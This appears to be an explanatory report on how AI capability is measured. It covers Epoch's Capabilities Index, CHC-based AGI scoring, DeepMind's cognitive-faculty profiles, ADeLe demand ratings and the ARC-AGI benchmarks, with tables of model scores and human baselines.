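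In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the curve. The original method found the single set of numbers with the smallest squared errors. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The published index is the average of a model's capability range. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

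The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces anything above 99.9% with 99.9%. Within days, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results. This is probably because the curve is nearly flat at the top, where a tiny change in score implies a large change in capability. At a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 69 points above a benchmark's difficulty and 99.99% puts it 92 points above, a difference in score too small to measure with a few hundred questions. The choice of cut-off will matter more as more tests saturate.

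### The trend and the latest scores

These are some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they are the anchors.

| Model | Released | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
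| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The first covers models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises by 6 points a year. The second starts in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. It covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

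In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the second trend line at the model's release in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, while the trend predicted about 168, with the 90% prediction interval ending at about 174. That is surprisingly high, but it is only one score, and Bogaart and colleagues warn against reading much into it. If progress has sped up, the index should show it fairly soon. In simulations described by Epoch AI, the method reliably detected when the rate of progress doubled within two to three months of the change.

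GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two models now top the index. But when Hong gave them tasks from Epoch's work, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

A model's score can change after its release even if the model itself does not. Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by November. Fable 5.1 had 164 when Lee compared it with Astra, and 166 by 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. New test results for a model can change its score, but Epoch AI points out that scores can also shift for models with no new results, because the index fits all the data together.

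In the invented example, the middle model's scores put the hard test 30 points above the easy one. If another model took both tests and its scores put them 36 points apart, the fit might then estimate the gap at 33. The new model, which took only the hard test, would gain 3 points without being retested. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such revisions. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, since few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. An index value should therefore be reported with its date, and comparisons are safest between values from the same fit.

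Sources disagree about whether a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. In Epoch's account the scale is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* rejects the idea that equal gains in score are equal gains in capability. The essay compares the index with IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130, because the intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model.

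The objection is correct because one could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the benchmark curves to match, and still predict exactly the same scores. The straight trend line would then bend upwards. The models would stay in the same order, but the claim that progress went from 6 points a year to 14 might not hold. There is some independent support for an acceleration, since Epoch found a similar break in some other measures of capability that do not share the index's scale.

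### One number or several?

A single capability number fits the scores well but not perfectly. Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual results, and the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

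The second principal component in Epoch AI's analysis has positive weights on tests of agents, such as operating a computer or doing tasks at a simulated company, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only just statistically distinguishable from noise, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. Epoch takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which models gain the abilities their developers work on.

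Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's capability using only its scores in that field. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra, with 166 overall, had a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A buyer choosing a programming assistant by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software score. The specialization can fade, though. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, by May 2026, two recent Claude models' mathematics scores were within a point of their general scores.

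Astra's 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general index of 170. Its mathematics and programming scores both compare it with other models, so they do not show that it is better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense. The separate indices also cannot show which field is advancing faster because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models moving from below its general score in a field to above it.

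The choice of tests also affects how models rank, so two composite indices can order the same models differently without either being mistaken. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, in line with Epoch's top two. Further down, it gives Claude Opus 5.5 59 points and the original GPT-6 Astra about 57, whereas Epoch puts the probability that the original Astra is ahead at 72%. The 72% reflects noise in the scores Epoch has, but not the effect of tests it might have included and didn't. Fable 5.2, the overall leader, also trails on some individual tests, such as Artificial Analysis' robotics test, where it scored 75 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79.

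All such indices are affected by the faults of the tests they combine. Developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates its index score. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so these models may be further behind the leading ones than they appear. Developers may also report only their better results. Epoch tries to limit that bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Conversely, a highly specialized model may get a low index score despite being excellent at its job.

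A single combined score works well for comparing generations of models, since the differences are large and show up on nearly every test. Results on the relevant kind of task are more useful than the combined score when choosing between two leading models released around the same time.

### Adding people to the scale

A single scale cannot fit both people and models, although one would be useful for measuring how far ahead or behind the models are. Most people score almost perfectly on the early ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. In the index's formula, a score above 50% means that capability is greater than difficulty. The results for people therefore require GPQA to be harder than ARC-AGI, but the results for those models require the reverse, so no choice of capabilities, difficulties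 or slopes can fit both.

A common factor describes differences between the test-takers in the data. If every model scores 5% on a test that people find easy, the test doesn't separate the models, so a factor analysis will give it no weight. Models' scores on the general factor could then rise for years without the models getting any closer to human performance on that test. Epoch's difficulty estimates have the same limitation, because they reflect how hard a task is for AI systems on average, not for people.

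In August 2026 researchers tried to get round this by giving the index four axes and including groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each model or group has an ability on each axis, and each benchmark has weights that determine how much each ability counts towards the score. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the result through the same S-shaped curve, with a minimum score to allow for lucky guesses. Strength on one axis can therefore make up for weakness on another. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

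| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and knowledge tests | unknown, as nobody had run these tests on leading models |

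This version was much better than a single-axis version at predicting scores the researchers had held back, which is good evidence that one number leaves out something real once people are included. The comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra and will have shifted since. The science result also needs care, because a test like GPQA rewards knowing a great many fields at once, which is only part of what a scientist does. On the hardest GPQA questions, skilled generalists got 22%, where guessing would give 25%, and specialists got 81%, compared with 95% for the best model.

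The table makes the positions of the human groups look more certain than they are. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had data, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different axes on different runs. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that a new release usually improves on the one before it. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places, and in those runs the best models were still below average adults on fluid intelligence. The human positions on the agentic axis are based on only a few measurements. Testing more people on the same long tasks would clarify the comparison more than testing more models would.

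## How does AI compare with people, ability by ability?

A pooled score ranks models against one another, but the model at the top may still fail at things most people find easy. Psychologists have a similar problem with IQ, since a single score doesn't show whether someone struggles with memory or with reading, so they use batteries of tests that measure each ability separately. In 2025 and 2026, groups led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and at Google DeepMind proposed similar batteries for AI.

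### A map of human abilities

Most modern intelligence tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a classification of human abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many short tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. For instance, people who can picture a shape after a rotation also tend to be good at working out which flat pattern folds into a cube, but their vocabulary predicts either skill less well. This pattern suggests that the two skills share an underlying ability, which CHC calls visual processing.

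Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of such data for a 1993 book and sorted abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering arbitrary pairs of items. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing, which account for the clusters. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so Carroll put a single general factor at the top. Kevin McGrew later merged this scheme with the work of Cattell and Horn, who had separated fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) from knowledge built up over a lifetime. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version, which include smell, touch and bodily movement as well as reasoning and memory.

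### Ten domains and two scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) adapts CHC into a test for AI systems. It defines an AGI as a system with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test excludes physical abilities and covers ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system that scored 100 would be an AGI. The paper grades GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

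| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 | inferring rules from examples or feedback |
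| Working memory | put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | sounds, most images, links between the two |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 | invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, mazes, half of perception |
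| Auditory processing | judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 | everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the three domains closest to school subjects, but only 28 of the other 70. Its total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 12 of those points came from visual, auditory and cross-modal tasks. The version of GPT-4 tested could not handle images or sound, so part of the rise reflects new kinds of input rather than better thinking.

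Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from new experience. A typical task is to apply a formatting standard that the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 could use anything in its current prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues found no appreciable ability to store it for later. They call using very long prompts in place of memory a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. This works for a task that takes an afternoon, but over weeks it requires much more computation and becomes unreliable.

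The division of points within each domain is harder to defend than the choice of domains. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Exceeding human level also earns no extra credit. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than any person, but this earned it only three of the ten points for speed. That cap is reasonable in a test of breadth, because without it a pocket calculator could score well on arithmetic alone.

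Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. A grader can use the best tests available at the time and rephrase questions to catch memorized answers. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two graders can give the same model different scores. The group accepts this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

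It is also unclear how far above GPT-5's 57% a typical graduate would score, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores from a sample of people. They concede that 100% represents mastery of everything tested rather than a typical university education. GPT-5's score is the share it met of a demanding checklist, with sample questions that many graduates would get wrong, such as the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

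These scores date from 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the models now in use are several generations newer. In September 2026, AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra and found no direct test results for some proposed dimensions of general intelligence. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja, who had also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

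### What an average conceals

A system that scores 57% in all ten domains has the same average as one that scores about 63% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. If the tenth domain is memory storage, the second system is slightly better in the other nine but can't remember what happened yesterday, so many jobs would be impossible for it.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, distinguishes the two systems. It is still 57% for the even system but zero for the uneven one, because a single zero score makes the whole product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a total can hide a missing ability, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall with no memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

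Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted a single number that takes imbalance into account. The ordinary and geometric means both belong to a family called generalized means:

generalized mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

Lowering p makes weak scores count for more. For a system with two scores, 90 and 10, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50, at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean, 30, as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, 18, at p = −1. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the weaker score, 10. Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve and uses the curve's average height as the coherence score.

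| Type of mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%, which makes little difference. His treatment of zeros matters much more. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, and the formula breaks down at zero when p is negative, so he replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. If he used a hundredth instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%, or 12 points higher. No memory test can distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so no evidence can settle which replacement to use.

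The coherence score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the five skills within auditory processing, GPT-5's 60% falls almost to zero, because the model got no points for speech sounds, rhythm or musical judgement. He takes this as a sign that the original domain scores are inflated. But the same rule would give a near-zero hearing score to a person who follows every conversation but has no musical ability. A severe penalty makes sense only for abilities that other tasks require.

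Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Fourati notes, in support of his measure, that these results are closer to the model's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are on unrelated scales and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match. A better check would be whether coherence scores predict which systems can complete long and varied jobs, but two models are too few to test that.

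Fourati models a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory storage score, which rises from zero to 30%. Its ordinary average would be just three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. By this measure, a modest memory would have been a larger advance than perfect scores in several other domains. The ten-domain profile already shows this, without anyone having to choose a range for p or a stand-in for zero.

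### Profiles against a human sample

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, drops the overall score altogether. It divides cognition into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than on CHC alone. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
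- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Mathematics and literacy are not separate faculties, so the subjects in which GPT-5 did best are not guaranteed a 30% share. Speed isn't a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the group wants evaluators to record it throughout.

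To evaluate a system, researchers first give it a broad range of tasks for each faculty, with questions its developers have not seen. The tasks should isolate one ability as far as possible, vary in format and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. The researchers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

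The largest gap in the AGI score is that it has no measured human level. Testing a sample of people would provide one, and would also change what counts as a weakness. On Hendrycks's checklist, a system loses points for failing a task even if most people fail it too. That failure alone would not place the system below most people on a DeepMind profile.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. A system could therefore fall short of the standard and still have a more even profile than most of the people it is compared with.

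The two frameworks also treat memory aids differently. If an assistant writes notes to a file each evening and reads them the next morning, Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know whether this was real storage or another contortion. DeepMind's framework assesses what a system can do, not how it does it, so the notes count if the assistant recalls what it should. For a fair comparison, though, the human participants would need notebooks too. Burnell and colleagues admit that tools can invalidate a test entirely. For example, a memory test that asks for historical dates would measure search ability instead if the system looked them up online.

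The 2026 paper profiles three invented systems and contains no results for real ones. The group found good existing tests for some faculties but large gaps for others, so Google and the data-science site Kaggle launched a public competition to help fill them. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, according to Burnell and colleagues. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June.

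*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that tests planning by asking a model to draw up a staff rota. Conventional software computes the best possible rota, so each answer gets a mark from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The smallest problems have 105 shift slots to fill and the largest have 3,360. The average mark across all the models tested fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

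The models' scores fell at different rates as the rotas grew. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97.7 to 88.1 on small rotas but lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones, so a test with only one size of problem could have put either model ahead. These results measure planning, but they cover only the first stage of DeepMind's protocol. Nobody can place the models on a profile without human results, because the scores compare them with a perfect rota, and a human manager might also score well below 100 on 3,360 slots.

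### Do human abilities exist in machines?

Both frameworks are based on the assumption that a list of human abilities is a sensible way to describe a machine. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that this assumption needs evidence. Psychologists validate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model is not part of that population, so its score may not have the usual meaning. The ability being tested may not apply to the model either, because psychologists derived it by studying people, who have bodies and social lives.

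GPT-5's profile illustrates the problem because it combines a full score for mathematics with no working long-term memory. A person who could store no new memories would never have learned calculus, so in people the mathematics score implies a working memory of this kind. GPT-5 acquired its knowledge in training, which stops before anyone uses the model. Fourati justifies the penalty for imbalance partly with evidence that human abilities depend on one another, but this evidence is weaker support for penalizing machines because some of those dependencies do not hold in them.

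Much of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study that gave three language models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits. The models tended to agree with statements however they were worded, like a person who claims to be both talkative and quiet. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in people. Ordinary consistency checks could still give good results, so a researcher who ran only those would have missed the problem.

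These results apply only partly to tests of ability, because questionnaires rely on honest and accurate self-description, while whether an answer to an algebra problem is correct doesn't depend on who gives it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that a poor fit may come from the method. When researchers inferred models' values from free-form text instead of tick-box answers, the results largely matched a structure already known from people.

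The more serious difficulty for ability tests is working out why a system failed. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test, the test-taker picks the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. Psychologists use it to measure reasoning because most people can see the shapes well. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given the same puzzles as text, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. The image version was measuring the models' ability to interpret images as much as their reasoning. Some of the three points that GPT-5 lost for on-the-spot reasoning may have the same cause.

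Factor analyses of models' own scores don't clearly support ten separate abilities either. Studies so far have found one to four main factors, depending on the tests and models. But they can't rule out the CHC domains, because ordinary benchmarks include few tests of hearing or long-term memory.

CHC may also miss some abilities that matter for machines. Factor analysis picks up only differences between test-takers, so it gives little weight to what nearly everyone can do. Almost every adult knows that a dropped glass will probably break, but a machine might not. Hendrycks and colleagues partly compensate by adding tests of common sense and of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible.

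The designers of both frameworks have reasons for starting with people anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that a century of testing has gone into CHC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that psychologists settled the domains before anyone argued about AGI. A developer therefore can't drop the domains in which its model does badly, though it could still choose tasks and weights that favor the model.

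Burnell and colleagues expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with laser scanners. Their list of faculties is meant to cover what people can do, because they think a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can manage. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show which weaknesses matter in practice.

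There is a strong case for using a list of human abilities as a checklist. Testing whether a system can do what people do requires a list of what people can do, even if the machine's skills cluster differently. That difference matters much more when someone uses a score to predict performance on other tasks. An examiner can test a person on a few dozen words and infer a good deal about their education. Every such inference about a machine needs to be checked, with more tasks for each ability and evidence that the results predict something outside the test.

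### Rating the demands of each question

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is an attempt to make those predictions directly. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The method starts by rating questions rather than AI systems. A rubric defines 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. A language model then rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. The group applied this method to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

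They then examined how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The rubric sets the levels, so adding models to the comparison does not change them, though it can change values on a pooled index.

If a question about the right dose of a drug is rated 2 for arithmetic and 4 for medical knowledge, a model with an ability of 3.5 in arithmetic and 3 in medical knowledge will probably get it wrong. The likely reason is a lack of medical knowledge, not poor arithmetic. A percentage score on a medical exam would not show which ability was lacking. Ratings can also show that a benchmark is mislabelled. One set of civil-service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, turned out to require specialist knowledge and metacognition as well.

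The group trained a simple program on the ratings and the models' past results to predict success on new questions. It was right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. That accuracy has to be compared with each model's success rate, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. Still, the approach can be tested in a way that the other frameworks have not yet been, because the predictions would be poor if the 18 scales poorly described what makes questions hard for machines.

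ADeLe still uses human categories, because people wrote its rubric using ideas from the study of human and animal minds. It also does not replace DeepMind's human sample, because an ability of 3 is a position on the rubric, not a population percentile. Comparing a model with people still requires giving people the same questions.

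## Can AI learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?

Chollet's definition of intelligence calls for testing how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks, whereas ADeLe rates questions so that an examiner can predict which ones a model will get right. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known attempt to build such a test, and they give people and machines the same tasks. The first version appeared in 2019, and the series is now run by ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop in 2024. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small video games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs. The leading models all scored under 1% in March 2026, but by November several scored above 97%.

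### The grid puzzles

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend a line until it hits a wall. Chollet restricted the puzzles to elementary ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning.

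AI did poorly on the puzzles for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. By the end of 2025, models from three companies had passed 90%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

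ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps. A puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its proposed solution to a puzzle using feedback, as the year's main new technique. Commercial models later scored much higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

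The foundation doubts that better reasoning explains all of this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles are really new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with both versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare digits in a prompt that did not mention ARC, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles use for those digits. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, which have been public since 2019, but only weakly supports the claim that it had practised on millions of imitations.

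### How a game works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games that an in-house studio made by hand. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its own competition. One of the public games, ls20, goes roughly like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of the actions available. Across all the games these are five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model gets a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should win.
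2. The player tries an action and sees what changes. Nothing moves between turns, so there is no hurry.
3. After some experiments, the player finds that the keys move an object around a map. The aim, which the player also has to discover, is to bring a symbol to another object that it matches. The symbol has to go through certain transformations on the way.
4. Success ends the level and a harder one begins, for seven levels in all. The first is a tutorial so easy that random play wins it about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

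The designers banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also needed the games to differ from one another, so they tested whether a single program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. They also ran bots that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure luck alone would not beat any level after the tutorial.

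### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each candidate game, always for the first time, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two people solved each one. The play counts in its report *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of those attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

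A model earns points for each level it finishes, according to the formula

level score = (baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

Each level is scored by dividing a human baseline, measured in actions, by the number of actions the model takes, then squaring the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. One that takes 100 would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops models at five times the baseline to save money. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Later levels carry more weight, with level 3 counting three times as much as level 1. A model that clears only the first three levels of a six-level game at exactly the baseline pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 29%. If it takes twice as many moves, it scores 7%. The final score is the average over all games.

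ARC Prize has used two baselines. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at the launch on 25 March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and no level could earn more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median of the players who completed the level, partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest route. It also raised the limit for a level to 115% so that fast levels can make up for a slow one.

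The stricter rule therefore applied to the first scores in March, and the median rule applied to all scores from May onwards, including GPT-6 Astra's. Readers of the launch paper could miss this change because its revised text, dated 20 April, already gives the median rule. The switch raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of the later rise.

Both baselines somewhat overstate human performance. *momom2's shortform* objects that comparing "100%" for people with under 1% for AI is close to p-hacking (choosing a statistic to get the desired result). The objection to the 100% figure is fair, because people who fail a level don't affect that level's baseline. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, which is still far above a model's 0.5%.

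### Eight months of scores

These are some of the scores ARC Prize has published. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports one of them, a late June score from the ARC Prize leaderboard.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | four leading models | all under 1% | standard |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard |
| 1 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | standard |
| 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard |
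| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | not labelled |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | not labelled |

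ARC Prize does not label the harness in its summary list, but its figure for GPT-6 is the one from the provider adapter, so the October and November scores probably come from similar setups.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an unusually detailed account of the failures behind the May scores. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning in 160 replays with written solutions, and people checked the findings. The most common failure was identifying an effect without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

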